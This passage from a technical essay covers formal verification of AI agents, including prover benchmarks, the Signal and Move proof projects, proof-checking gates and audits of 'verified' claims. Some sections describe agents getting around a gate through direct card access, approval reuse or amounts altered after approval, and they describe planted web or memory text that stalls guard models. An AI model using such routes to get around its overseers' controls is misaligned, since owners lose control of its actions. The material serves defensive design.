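Language models can be much better at writing correct code than at proving it correct. VeriContest, a benchmark from May 2026, contains 946 programming-contest problems in Rust. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92.18% of them, but when given correct code and its specification, it produced a proof for only 13.95%. The missing pieces included loop invariants, which serve the same purpose as the condition on s + h. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), which appeared five months after the benchmark, reports these scores.

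Provers have little room left to improve on Verina, a set of 189 tasks based on introductory programming exercises. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* gives scores of 100% for the company's own prover, Aleph, and 96.8% for Harmonic's prover, Aristotle.

VeriSoftBench is closer to working software. Xin and colleagues took 500 statements from 23 real projects, including compilers and cryptographic protocols, and removed their proofs. They gave each model either the whole project or a selection containing the definitions and lemmas that the original proof used.

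| Model | Solved with selected context | Solved with the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 5.6% | 5.2% |

Goedel-Prover-V2 is specialized for formal mathematics, so its low score suggests that skill at mathematics doesn't transfer automatically. The models in the table date from late 2025, and later systems do much better. On an easier subset of 100 tasks, where the prover could also see earlier lemmas from the same file, Xin and colleagues measured 65% for Gemini 3 Pro and 69% for Aristotle. Logical Intelligence lists the same two scores for a set of 100 software-verification tasks and reports 94% for Aleph.

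By autumn 2026, very large proofs had become almost routine. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote on his blog, Computational Complexity (2026), that Anthropic had formalized all of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean the week before and "hardly caused a stir".

### Signal's encryption code

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof Code had proved security properties of the code that encrypts messages in the app Signal. WhatsApp and Google Messages also use Signal's protocol. The proofs cover the compiled form of Signal's encryption library, libsignal, for one type of processor. Working on compiled code avoids the need to trust the compiler but makes the proofs much longer.

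According to Libnanews' *Signal* (2026), the proofs cover two parts of the protocol. PQXDH lets two people agree on a secret key at the start of a conversation, even if one of them is offline, and the Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys. The properties include keeping messages confidential, authenticating the people exchanging them, and protecting messages sent before and after an attacker briefly gets into a device.

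Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* and ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) describe the work in roughly these stages:

1. Agents wrote Lean definitions of how the processor's instructions, its memory and the operating system behave.
2. People and several AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one.
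3. Agents running on Gemini 4 Carbon proved the mathematics behind the protocol, in just over 1.2 million lines of Lean.
4. The agents wrote another 5.3 million lines to show that the compiled code behaves as specified.
5. Agents audited the result and marked 1% of the codebase for people to examine.

The whole project took four weeks. For comparison, *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that verifying the seL4 microkernel, the core of a small operating system, took about twenty person-years. DeepMind had a head start because others had already verified smaller parts of Signal's code. It has not revealed the cost of the project.

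The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which specify the properties and describe the machine. That is still a lot to get right, and Lean would not detect a mistake in those lines that made the theorem less meaningful.

To test for such mistakes, the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases, AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure, which is a stronger result than failing to prove it secure. The proofs also show that the specifications are strict enough to exclude at least these two real bugs.

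The proofs leave out group chats, the use of one account on several devices, and some of the protections against quantum computers, according to Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?* The researchers also assumed that certain basic cryptographic functions are secure, without checking their code, and they did not verify the rest of the Signal app. Tom's Hardware points out that the theorem about the encryption library would still be true if somebody added code to the app that copied messages after decrypting them.

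DeepMind's researchers spent most of their effort on specifications and concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Lim and colleagues independently take the same position. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the DeepMind researchers, told Wired that the researchers don't want AI to generate both the goals and the proofs. He compared this to sitting an exam you wrote yourself, in remarks reproduced in Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*.

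### The Move borrow checker

A smaller project shows more clearly what people still had to do. Move is a programming language for contracts that handle money on blockchains. If a Move program stores a reference to one field of a record and then replaces the whole record, the reference points to data that may no longer exist, and an attacker might be able to exploit this. Move's borrow checker examines each program before it runs and rejects those that could make such mistakes.

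Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions*, designed a new borrow checker for Move. One of them, Ilya Sergey, worked with the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, to prove in Lean that programs the checker accepts never cause the errors it is meant to prevent. The development took 27 working days and came to about 39,000 lines. Nowacki and colleagues estimate that such work would traditionally take a person-year, while the estimate in the presentation from Lean is five to six months.

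Sergey encoded the rules of the borrow checker, and the AI generated nearly everything else while he reviewed its work. He rarely wrote any proof himself. He spent most of his effort reading outlines, breaking large statements into lemmas (one theorem needed 153) and stopping attempts that were not making progress.

The hardest part was finding a strong enough invariant. The final version had 35 clauses, and the AI suggested most of them. When a case failed, the AI proposed ways to strengthen the invariant, and Sergey decided whether to keep, rewrite or reject them. This is the loop from the payment example on a much larger scale, with a person choosing among the proposals.

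When a proof needed a new idea, the AI often chose the wrong strategy. At one point it had to show that writing new data through one reference would not invalidate the others, and it tried to do this by proving that all references existing at the same time are connected. That is false for references that the program created separately. The correct argument used the fact that the new data has the same type as the old, so every path that led to a field before still leads to one. Sergey also had to design a better way of representing one kind of data, and he repeatedly corrected steps where the AI had mixed up which of two conditions was stronger.

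Some automatic systems try to avoid wasting effort on false statements. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* notes that Mistral AI's prover Leanstral tries to prove the negation of any property it fails to prove. This could help identify a false lemma, but someone would still have to think of a true one to replace it.

The AI was best at repairing proofs after a change. Adding support for lists affected more than 30 files but took one day, because each file needed much the same alteration. Adding a kind of data that can have several forms took five days, because it required a new design.

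Since the AI had written most of the definitions and the final theorem, the researchers had to check that it had proved the right thing. They ran the Lean version of the borrow checker on 156 programs from Move's test suite and confirmed that it accepted and rejected the same ones as the real version. They also ran 31 programs and compared the outcomes.

The theorem's 23 preconditions could also have contradicted one another, which would have made the theorem true but useless. To rule this out, the researchers had Lean confirm that each of the 31 test runs met all the preconditions.

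The failed proofs also revealed three mistakes in the borrow checker's rules that neither testing nor reading the code had uncovered. Two were slips in the formal version, and the third was a design flaw that caused the checker to reject some valid programs.

### What carries over to an agent's obligations

None of the benchmarks above measures how often a model can prove that an agent follows its owner's policy. The existing proofs about agents are encouraging. A language model wrote the proofs of Tether's seven invariants for coding agents. *PerMIT* (2026) describes Lean proofs about an agent's long-term memory, where an attacker might plant instructions for later. One of its theorems states that, under stated conditions, the agent's operations and replies are the same in two runs even if attackers plant different material in each. As the salary example showed, a gate that watches a single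 run can't establish a property like this. These proofs show that models or people can prove such statements, but not how often a prover would succeed with a new one before a deadline.

Most compliance obligations should be easier to prove than the theorems in these projects. Proving that a third hotel booking stays within 2,000 euros takes two lines of arithmetic, which a solver can find without a language model. The harder obligations will probably resemble the invariants for Move or for payments on hold, where the main task is to find the right condition.

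Unfamiliar definitions could still make proofs harder to find. A prover trained on thousands of theorems about prime numbers won't have been trained on one company's definition of a "committed total". Xin and colleagues found that success fell as a proof depended on more of a project's own definitions, especially when those relied on further definitions. Owners can reduce the problem by keeping contracts short and giving the prover only the definitions relevant to the tool in question. In VeriSoftBench, selected context raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by about six percentage points, but the researchers selected it using the original proofs, and an owner with a new obligation has no such proof.

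The experience with Move suggests that proofs will be easy to repair after some changes to the world model. If a bank adds a fixed fee to every payment, a language model may be able to repair all the affected proofs in the same way. If the bank starts letting merchants take further charges from a payment that has already settled, s + h no longer includes everything the agent might owe. A person or a language model must then find a new invariant before any repair can succeed.

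An agent's deadlines are the biggest difference from these projects, which had weeks to finish. Even on VeriSoftBench, models could submit up to 32 versions of a proof, including repairs, and the checker could spend up to five minutes on each. Checking them all in sequence could take two hours and 40 minutes, plus the time the model needs to write them. In the earlier example of an agent making a purchase while its computing jobs run, the proof expires after ten minutes. That leaves time for only two such checks, so the agent would need to prove the difficult lemmas in advance and leave only a short calculation for the moment of purchase.

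## What proof search must achieve for a working agent

If the agent can't finish its proof in time, the gate blocks the purchase. When the gate is sound, a weak prover doesn't make the agent break its rules, but it stops the agent from acting. An agent with no prover would keep the family's trip within 2,000 euros only because it could never book a hotel. Likewise, the guarantee that Ciliberto and colleagues prove doesn't ensure that a request will ever run or that the travel agency will earn its fee.

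Unlike a checker, a prover can fail fairly often and still be useful, depending on how much harm each refusal does. Paying an invoice can usually wait until tomorrow, but some jobs can't be delayed.

### When stopping does harm

Bringsjord and colleagues would suspend a hospital robot whenever automated reasoning gives no verdict. In their example, this works for robot R1 if the life support keeps running without it. But suspending robot R2 delays a patient's pain drug, which R2 has a duty not to do, so the suspension breaks the code. A moving car has the same problem, because it continues on its old course at full speed if the gate refuses a steering command.

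In such cases the designers need a fallback, an action they have already proved safe, so that the gate can start it without any search. Every other action must leave the fallback possible. For example, a car travelling at 30 metres a second, with brakes that can slow it by 6 metres a second every second, needs 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. If the gate checks the road twice a second, the car covers another 15 metres between checks, so it can put off braking until the next check only if at least 90 metres ahead are clear.

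Now suppose 100 metres are clear and the agent asks to speed up to 36 metres a second. The stopping distance would rise to 108 metres, so the gate must block the request, even though the car could drive on for more than two seconds without hitting anything.

The rules must also hold during the fallback. Ciliberto and colleagues show how to prove this for the agent that runs computing jobs, whose contract reserves 10 euros for a shutdown of up to 5 minutes at 2 euros a minute. After u minutes of shutdown, the bill has risen by at most 2u euros and can still rise by at most 2(5 − u). These two amounts always add up to the 10 euros reserved, so the bill can't pass the limit during the shutdown. The contract reserves time before its deadline in the same way. If only money is short, the control step stops the jobs and leaves the contract open, but if time is short, it also closes the contract.

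For a ventilator, the right fallback is probably to keep running at the last approved settings. If a nurse may take 20 minutes to arrive, the proof has to cover at least 20 minutes, including the ways the patient's condition could change in that time. This may require a medical model that nobody has.

*Agents as Software* (2026) separates violations that an agent can correct, by refreshing its data or making a new plan, from those that cross a point of no return. *RESCUE* (2026) measures where that point lies for robots. It goes back to saved moments in a run, tries an intervention from each, and compares the period in which the robot could still recover with when a monitor raised the alarm. An alarm after this period may be accurate, but it is too late to help. The recovery procedure also matters. When *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) removed the recovery component from a system that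 governs robots, successful recoveries fell from 93.0% to 31.1%.

### What to measure

An owner first needs to know what share of the true obligations a prover can prove. This is hard to calculate because nobody knows whether an unresolved obligation is true. Suppose that out of 1,000 obligations, the search finds proofs for 900 and counterexamples for 60, and leaves 40 unresolved. The prover's share is then between 95.7% (900 of 940), if those 40 are all true, and 100%, if they are all false. Test results should therefore include the number of proofs, counterexamples and unresolved obligations.

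How long a proof takes to find matters only relative to how long it stays valid. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes certificates for systems that change over time, such as proof that a system never enters an unsafe region, and an SMT solver or Lean verifies them. It succeeded for 81 of 105 systems and took 472 seconds on average, which would fit within a ten-minute limit. But for proofs that a system never leaves a given region, it succeeded in only 7 of 13 cases and took 705 seconds on average. These averages leave out the failures, so an owner would learn more from the share of obligations proved before the deadline.

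The average cost of a proof can also be much higher than the typical cost. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) reports that using a language model cost an average of $0.36 per proof in one benchmark and $1.03 in another, with medians of $0.07 and $0.37. A few hard proofs must have accounted for much of the spending. If each payment needed a $0.36 proof, an agent that makes 10,000 payments a day would spend $3,600 a day on proofs, so it makes sense to use the language model only for obligations that a solver can't settle.

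A prover should also keep working when somebody rewrites a rule without changing its meaning. *TLA-Verus* (2026) tested this with 500 pairs of a specification and a property, each in two formal versions, one produced by a fixed algorithm and the other by a language model. Proofs cost $1.67 for the algorithm's versions and $2.07 for the language model's. The proofs were about equally long, but the prover needed more attempts with the language model's versions. Two thirds of the proofs for those versions had at least one error involving triggers, the patterns that determine when a solver applies a "for every" statement, compared with 8% for the algorithm's versions. Owners can run a similar test by renaming a field or adding a bank fee, then counting how many old obligations the prover can no longer prove.

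Finally, an owner can measure how much a failure report helps by comparing how often the agent finds a permitted action with and without the report. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tries to cancel a reservation without checking whether the passenger has already flown. The refusal identifies the missing check, the agent carries it out, and the cancellation succeeds. With only an "unknown" result, the agent would have had to guess what was missing.

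Guidance of this kind can help an agent complete more work. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), the Agent-C system uses a solver to steer a language model towards a permitted call as the model writes it. This raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its score for useful work from 66.1% to 70.6%.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step needs a proof, and one missing proof ends the task. If the prover succeeds 99% of the time, the agent would finish only about 37% of its tasks, because 0.99^100 is about 0.37. For the agent to finish 95%, the prover would need to succeed on about 99.95% of steps, missing roughly one proof in 2,000.

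Retrying a failed proof search helps less than it would if failures were independent, because a prover often fails on obligations it can't prove at all. Suppose 15% of obligations need a proof idea the prover can't generate, and each attempt at one of the others succeeds 94% of the time. The prover then succeeds on about 80% of obligations with one attempt and about 85% with three, and further attempts can't raise the rate above 85%. If every attempt instead had an independent 80% chance of success, three attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%.

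There are other ways to reach the target besides improving the prover. If simple arithmetic reliably settles 90 of the 100 steps, a 99% success rate on the other ten lets the agent finish about 90% of its tasks. Recovery can help even more. If the prover still fails on 1% of all steps, but the agent finds another permitted way forward in 95% of those cases, only one step in 2,000 ends the task. That is about the rate the agent needs to finish 95% of its tasks.

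### How fast the existing systems are

Published timings cover very different tasks. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* timed a simple policy check on a robot's next action. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) turns each rule into an automaton, a small machine that updates the rule's status after every action. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) combines fixed checks with a language model that judges doubtful cases. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) proposes Lean proofs for financial agents and gives a time for checking a finished proof.

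| System | What it timed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| *Harnessing Embodied Agents* | Policy check on one robot action | 0.29 microseconds (mean) |
| *Type-Checked Compliance* | Lean's kernel checking one proof | About 5 microseconds |
| Xiao and colleagues | Checking 43 rules before a tool call | 0.59 milliseconds (median), 1.38 (99th percentile) |
| *Agent-Sentry* | Fixed checks on a whole run | Under 10 milliseconds |
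| *Agent-Sentry* | One verdict from a language model | 1.2 seconds (mean) |
| He and colleagues | Planning one turn of a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.67 seconds (median), 7.84 (99th percentile) |
| *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* | Finding one proof about a program | 165 seconds (mean) |
| *LLM2Cert* | Finding and verifying one certificate | 472 seconds (mean of successes) |

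The longest time is more than a billion times the shortest. The fastest systems evaluate a rule or check a finished proof, while the two slowest have to find a proof. A car travelling at 30 metres a second moves about 4 centimetres in 1.38 milliseconds and almost 5 kilometres in 165 seconds. A driving system therefore has to evaluate rules directly within each control cycle and do any search beforehand. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that AgentSpec, a run-time rule system that researchers have tried on driving software, adds only milliseconds per rule.

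In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues thought provers could already handle up to four million formulas fast enough for a robot. They cited 2004 work by Friedland and colleagues, but gave no timings of their own at that scale. They also acknowledged that translating their logics into first-order logic would make proofs slow to find.

The systems that later achieved such speeds use far smaller sets of rules. Xiao and colleagues' test used 43 rules, and each benchmark from He and colleagues needed between 24 and 41 formulas. Amazon's solvers work mostly on short policies. AlphaProof Code had four weeks for its proofs about Signal. None of this work shows a prover handling four million formulas while a robot waits for the result.

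The number of formulas doesn't reliably predict how hard a problem is. Given four million formulas, a prover may finish almost at once if it quickly picks out the ten that are relevant. The puzzle of fitting 21 jobs onto 20 machines has only 4,221 conditions, but its shortest resolution proof is enormous.

### Making search fast enough

The most reliable method is to write rules in a decidable language. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* uses Datalog, a language of simple if-then rules, so its gate always reaches a decision. However, Xiao and colleagues point out that these Datalog policies can require something to happen before an action, but not after it. If an owner keeps rules that the language can't express, they have to be checked by a less certain method. In *Lean4Agent* (2026), ordinary Python programs may check conditions that Lean can't decide, and a language model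 judges conditions defined only in everyday language.

A designer can also replace an exact calculation with a cautious estimate, as Solko-Breslin and colleagues do for the risk of a leak, but the gate may then block some harmless actions.

Reusable lemmas about each tool, such as the most a payment can cost, also reduce the work. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest packaging them with the tools they describe. Somebody has to maintain the lemmas, and a prover can still misuse them. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* had a language model prepare lemmas beforehand, which cost an average of $0.12 to $0.17 for each later proof. Of 25 failures it analysed, 12 came from lemmas that conflicted with definitions already in use. In six others, the extra material led the model to try a different strategy, which failed.

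Verifying larger pieces of a plan in advance can help a lot. In one study, He and colleagues built a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures, such as cancelling a reservation or paying a refund, and let the agent combine them. Using an automatic verifier with a limit of ten seconds for each state in a plan, and up to eight retries, they verified 65 of 68 plans built from the library, but only 38 of 60 that the agent wrote from scratch. The share that passed on the first attempt was 48.5% with the library and 23.3% without it. But somebody has to build the library and revise it when the airline changes its policy. An agent that prepares proofs for several possible next actions will also prepare some it never uses.

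Delayed obligations give the agent more time, but it must allow for what could change during the delay. In the example of the computing jobs, each extra minute of delay reduces what the agent can spend on its purchase by 2 euros. If the jobs cost 20 euros a minute, allowing for ten minutes would reduce it by 200 euros. This method therefore works best when little can change while the agent searches.

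Running several provers at once saves time if they fail on different problems. Suppose a solver and a language model can each prove 80% of the obligations. Together they might prove all of them, or still only 80% if they fail on the same ones. The owner pays to run both either way. In Ciliberto and colleagues' system, each new request cancels the check of the previous one, so the agent has to run the provers on its own side and should submit only the first proof they find.

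When all of this fails, a person can step in. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and 1% of them remain unresolved. If a person needs five minutes for each, those 100 cases would take more than eight hours. At 0.05%, the five remaining cases would take 25 minutes. People also get tired and sleep, so an agent that works through the night needs a fallback that stays safe until morning.

The guarantee depends on what the human overseer is allowed to do. Bringsjord and colleagues would give overseers an interactive system for sending questions to provers and to programs that look for counterexamples. If an overseer uses it to find the missing lemma, the gate can check the completed proof and the guarantee still holds. If the overseer instead approves the action without a proof, its safety depends on the overseer's judgment. The owner should record these approvals separately and, if similar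 cases keep coming up, add a lemma or change the rule.

### Inputs that make proofs hard to find

An attacker who can't get a false proof past the checker may still benefit from stopping the agent from finding a valid one. For example, a competitor might want a purchasing agent to miss an auction. Research on language models suggests that such attacks are practical. *SMTrap* (2026) found that puzzles designed to need a lot of search made a reasoning model work at least five times as long as earlier attacks did. *From Shield to Target* (2026) showed that text planted on a web page can make a language model that guards an agent use excessive computing time, which delays the agent even if the guard's verdict is correct.

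A designer can limit how much work outsiders cause the prover by controlling how their material enters a proof obligation. If an invoice can supply only an amount and an account number, its author can't make the proof's logical structure more complex. The prover can also try fast methods first and limit the time and money it spends on each outside party, so one supplier's invoices can't use up the budget for everyone else's.

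Even with these limits, an attacker can deliberately trigger the fallback by causing a timeout. If a car's fallback is to brake to a halt, an attacker who triggers it repeatedly may be able to block a motorway or cause a rear-end collision. Designers therefore have to check whether the fallback is safe when an attacker controls its timing.

### The evaluation that contracts need

Ciliberto and colleagues set out what a practical test of their contracts should measure:

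1. **Does the contract capture the intended task?** The test should include adversarial examples that satisfy the contract but defeat its purpose, such as a flight and a hotel in different cities.
2. **Can the agent find the proofs in time?** This requires measuring how long search and checking take, how often lemmas are reused, and how many requests expire before the gate can approve them.
3. **Does the system complete useful work at an acceptable cost?** The cost includes writing the contract and running the control step, and the comparison should use other safeguards on the same tasks.

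They also want every result to include completed tasks alongside violations and refusals, so that a system can't score well by refusing everything. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent's decision from the task's result. An agent may fail to finish a task because it correctly stopped, or finish it after a decision that its policy forbade, so a test should score the two separately.

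Some researchers have started on the first question. *MANTRA* (2026) uses a solver to look for sequences of tool calls on which a set of compliance checks and a formal world model disagree. This can reveal that one of them is wrong, but it would miss a mistake common to both. For each benchmark, He and colleagues had people spend a few hours comparing the formal rules with the original policies clause by clause. When they later audited the results, they still found wrong and missing rules.

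He and colleagues have come closest to answering the third question. They tested four language models on 207 tasks involving airline reservations, shop orders and work with files, and compared their system, Soteria, with three other safeguards and with no safeguard. Soteria verifies a plan before the agent acts, and a monitor then checks each call. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the test:

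| Tasks | Completed without a safeguard | Completed without a safeguard or any violation | Completed with Soteria, no violations | Cost per task, without and with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 and $0.80 |
| Shop | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37 and $0.64 |
| Files and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97 and $0.43 |

On the airline and shop tasks, the agent completed much more work with Soteria, though at a higher cost. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes one way a gate can have this effect, by blocking an action that would have silently corrupted the records and made the task impossible to finish. On the file tasks, the agent completed fewer tasks with Soteria, but more of them were free of violations.

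He and colleagues counted violations of the same rules that their monitor enforces, so the absence of violations is limited evidence that the agent followed the airline's policy. A rule that misstated the policy would not have shown up in the count. The verified plans also made a fairly modest contribution to task success. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, the agent succeeded 44% of the time with an unverified plan. Verifying the plan raised this to 46%, the library of sub-plans raised it to 50%, and the monitor, which evaluates rules directly, raised it to 60%. In five further runs with fewer planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

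The second question remains the least explored. *LLM2Cert* and *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* measured search times, but for statements about physical systems and ordinary programs. Soteria's monitor doesn't require a proof of each call from the agent, so we can't learn from its results how often an agent would find one. None of these studies counts requests that expired while a prover was still working. Researchers could measure this by giving a prover the obligations from recorded bookings and payments, with their real time limits, and including some requests from people trying to make the search fail.

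## Judging a claim that an agent is verified

Vendors who say that an agent is "verified" or that it "proves" its compliance may have very different kinds of evidence. An auditor should first find out which kind the vendor has, then look for ways the agent could break its rules while that evidence remains valid.

### What does the vendor call a proof?

The strongest evidence is a derivation that a kernel has checked. It covers every case the world model allows, and it exists before the agent acts. Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock requires a checked derivation for each call, while Tether has one for each of its invariants. An owner needs this evidence when a rule must hold in more situations than anyone can list.

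Some vendors use "proof" to mean that the gate evaluates a rule directly, computing whether one action complies given the facts it has. This is enough for a spending limit when the fee is known. But it doesn't show whether permitted actions can add up to a violation, or whether the facts are right. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) specify a gate in *From Intent to Execution Grant* whose decisions a separate program can verify from the policies and evidence supplied. They acknowledge that a verified decision doesn't establish that the evidence is true or that the recorded request is what the person wanted. A gate that accepts a forged invoice as evidence can correctly derive that the agent may pay it.

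A cryptographic certificate, like the ones Gabbay proposes, is useful when the evidence is private or too long for every recipient to read.

A vendor that calls an agent "verified" may also mean that the agent's actions are kept in a signed log. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, describes a record for each important action that includes who authorized it, what the agent assumed, who approved it and how it turned out. Other people can replay the record later, even if the company has since moved to a different agent system. In Wang's tests on 96 recorded runs, removing the part that protects the records' integrity made the "proofs" unstable but didn't change which actions the system allowed or sent for review. That part therefore doesn't help justify the system's decisions.

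Wang also acknowledges a limit: some agent systems let the recorder stop an action, while others only report the action afterwards. Each record therefore includes an entry showing which applied. An auditor should check this entry, because a record marked "observe only" may accurately describe a forbidden payment that the recorder could not stop.

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) combines a log with a gateway that allows or refuses each step. A recorder signs every entry and includes a hash of the previous one. A hash is a short value computed from data, and finding two different texts with the same hash is practically impossible. If someone changes a price in entry 5, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 6. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite every later entry and forge the recorder's signatures. A validator also checks that each recorded effect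 had a valid permission and that no effect followed a refusal. In a small prototype, the whole system added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal task.

The validator can't detect an event that nobody recorded. Rhodes and Kang therefore assume "trace completeness", meaning that every lasting effect has an entry, sealed before the effect occurs. If the agent pays someone through a different system, the chain of fingerprints remains intact even though the payment is missing from it.

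A log is good evidence in a dispute about who approved a trade last March. It gives no guarantee about the agent's next trade.

### Does every action pass through the gate?

A proof for every call is of little use if the agent can act without making a call. In computer security, the requirement that every access go through the check is called complete mediation. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out this principle in 1975.

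For an agent, Ciliberto and colleagues take this to mean that it may change the outside world, the Airlock's records or a running tool only through requests that the Airlock runs. This rules out other routes such as shared files, network connections and messages to other programs. Each tool also receives only the input that the Airlock checked. Otherwise the agent could get approval for a payment of 30 and change the amount to 300 before the tool reads it.

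An agent might also get around a gate by using one approval several times. Wu and colleagues tested their reference program by making 32 simultaneous attempts to use a single approval. They repeated this 100 times, and exactly one attempt succeeded each time. The program kept all its approvals in one computer's memory, so a company that runs its gate on several machines would need to do its own test.

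If the agent can get around the gate, a better world model usually won't help. Suppose the agent has its own copy of the card details and can pay directly. Taking the details away is much easier than modelling those payments. If a direct payment doesn't change the ledger, the ledger no longer matches the account. If the ledger does change but the tool models leave out direct payments, the accepted proofs don't cover them. The designers could add to every model the possibility that the agent spends any amount at any moment, but then every call could break the budget, so the agent couldn't prove any call safe and the gate would refuse them all.

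The agent can keep some direct access if the models cover everything it could do with that access and the rules still hold. Looking up train times on a public website might qualify.

It is easy to overlook that when an agent uses a language model on someone else's servers, the company running the model receives whatever the agent sends it, before the agent makes any tool call. Ciliberto and colleagues note that the parties must decide whether this company is an allowed recipient. If it isn't, they can run the model on a machine they control. In the travel contract, the agent never sees the passport's contents, so it can't send them to the company.

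An auditor can test mediation by listing every password, key and network route the agent can use, then switching off the gate and asking the agent to make a small payment. If the payment goes through, the agent can act without a proof.

### Do the model, the records and the rule match the world?

Even with complete mediation, a proof is about a formal description of the world. Ciliberto and colleagues identify three conditions that connect this description to what actually happens.

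Coverage means that the model of a tool includes every state the tool can bring about, even those that last only a moment. Suppose the model of a booking tool allows the committed total only to stay the same or rise by 700 euros. If the connection drops, the tool might try again and book the room twice. The total would then rise by 1,400 euros, a case the proof does not cover.

Fidelity means that the recorded state stays true of the world. Suppose the Airlock's record is "a room is held until Friday", and the hotel cancels on Wednesday. The unchanged record is now false. Checking that the confirmation came from the hotel doesn't prevent this, because the check can't show whether the hotel will keep its promise. A more cautious record, "the hotel confirmed a room on Monday", would still be true after the cancellation, but it wouldn't show that the family has somewhere to sleep.

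Adequacy means that if the records are true and the formal rule holds, the situation is safe in the sense people intended. Suppose a family wants to spend at most 2,000 euros, but the contract sets that limit separately for each of the family's two payment providers. Even if the models and records are perfect, the family can still spend 4,000, and only changing the rule will prevent this.

The travel budget shows how the conditions work together. For each payment j, let r_j be the limit in the Airlock's ledger, u_j the limit the payment provider has issued, and a_j the amount merchants have charged. The ledger describes the account correctly if, for every payment,

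a_j ≤ u_j ≤ r_j

The contract keeps the sum of all the r_j at or below the budget B. Adding up the inequalities gives

total charged = Σ a_j ≤ Σ r_j ≤ B

so adequacy follows by arithmetic. The condition u_j ≤ r_j depends mainly on the Airlock's code, which enters each limit in the ledger before asking the provider to issue it. Developers can prove that the code does this. The condition a_j ≤ u_j depends on the provider, whose software neither party wrote. If the provider lets merchants exceed a limit by a certain margin, the ledger has to include that margin. Charges that arrive after the contract closes are already covered, as long as nobody can issue new payments and the provider keeps to its limits.

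### How Tether's researchers tested its reading of commands

The designers of a booking tool can write its model from the documentation. But a coding agent can run almost any command, so Tether has to infer what each command did from its system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or send data. If Tether misses a copy of a sensitive file, the copy keeps too low a label and the policy may let it out, even though the Lean proofs about the policy all remain valid.

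Sistla and colleagues therefore tested this step with automatically generated workflows:

1. A generator creates a chain of file operations. For example, data might go from the company's inventory to a temporary file, then to a report, and then to the internet.
2. It translates the chain directly into the correct sequence of abstract actions. The policy monitor computes from these whether to allow the workflow and which labels the files should end up with.
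3. For each operation, it picks a random way to carry it out on a real computer, such as a copy command, several programs passing data along, or a transfer inside the operating system. The result is a script.
4. Tether runs the script and infers the actions from the system calls, and the monitor computes the decision and labels again.
5. If the two results differ, Tether may have misread the script.

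This works without a person judging each test, because the right answer is set before the generator writes the script. But the method can reveal only mistakes that involve ways of moving data that somebody built into the generator.

System calls often don't show exactly where data went, and in those cases Tether treats the data as having gone everywhere it could have. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. This caution can block harmless runs. Tether blocked 74 of 1,590 such runs, and in 17 of these the agent had run a command such as a whole-disk search, which opens secret files even if the agent never uses their contents.

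Tether's model excludes several kinds of behaviour. Tether can't follow a program that keeps running in the background after its command has finished, or track data through a database, but it can detect and block both. It also blocks two ways of moving data that avoid the usual system calls. It can't recognise an attack that depends on the meaning of a text, such as a harmful change to code in a file that the agent is allowed to edit.

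Tether's perfect record against attacks excludes runs whose actions it couldn't model. In a wider analysis of the two benchmarks, 28.2% of runs in one and 22.1% in the other required a judgment about content. In another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, Tether could detect background programs or database use but could only block them or ask a person.

### Where verified systems have failed

Verified systems do fail in practice, often because of problems their proofs don't cover. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Fonseca and colleagues that traced failures in verified distributed systems to the specifications and to interactions with unverified components.

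HACL\*, a verified cryptographic library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux, has had similar problems. Its developers generated 135,000 lines of code from a verified version, and 1,800 unverified lines connect this code to different machines. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) reports that in nine years the developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found errors in the unverified lines, usually when they ran the library on machines the developers hadn't tested it on.

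Karthikeyan Bhargavan, a co-founder of Cryspen, which develops verified cryptography, wrote this in February 2026 during a dispute about the company's newer library, libcrux. Nadim Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software had just published several vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Bhargavan replied that one recent bug was in a fallback routine and another in an unverified wrapper, and that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. He also stressed that only part of libcrux was verified and that its documentation set out which part.

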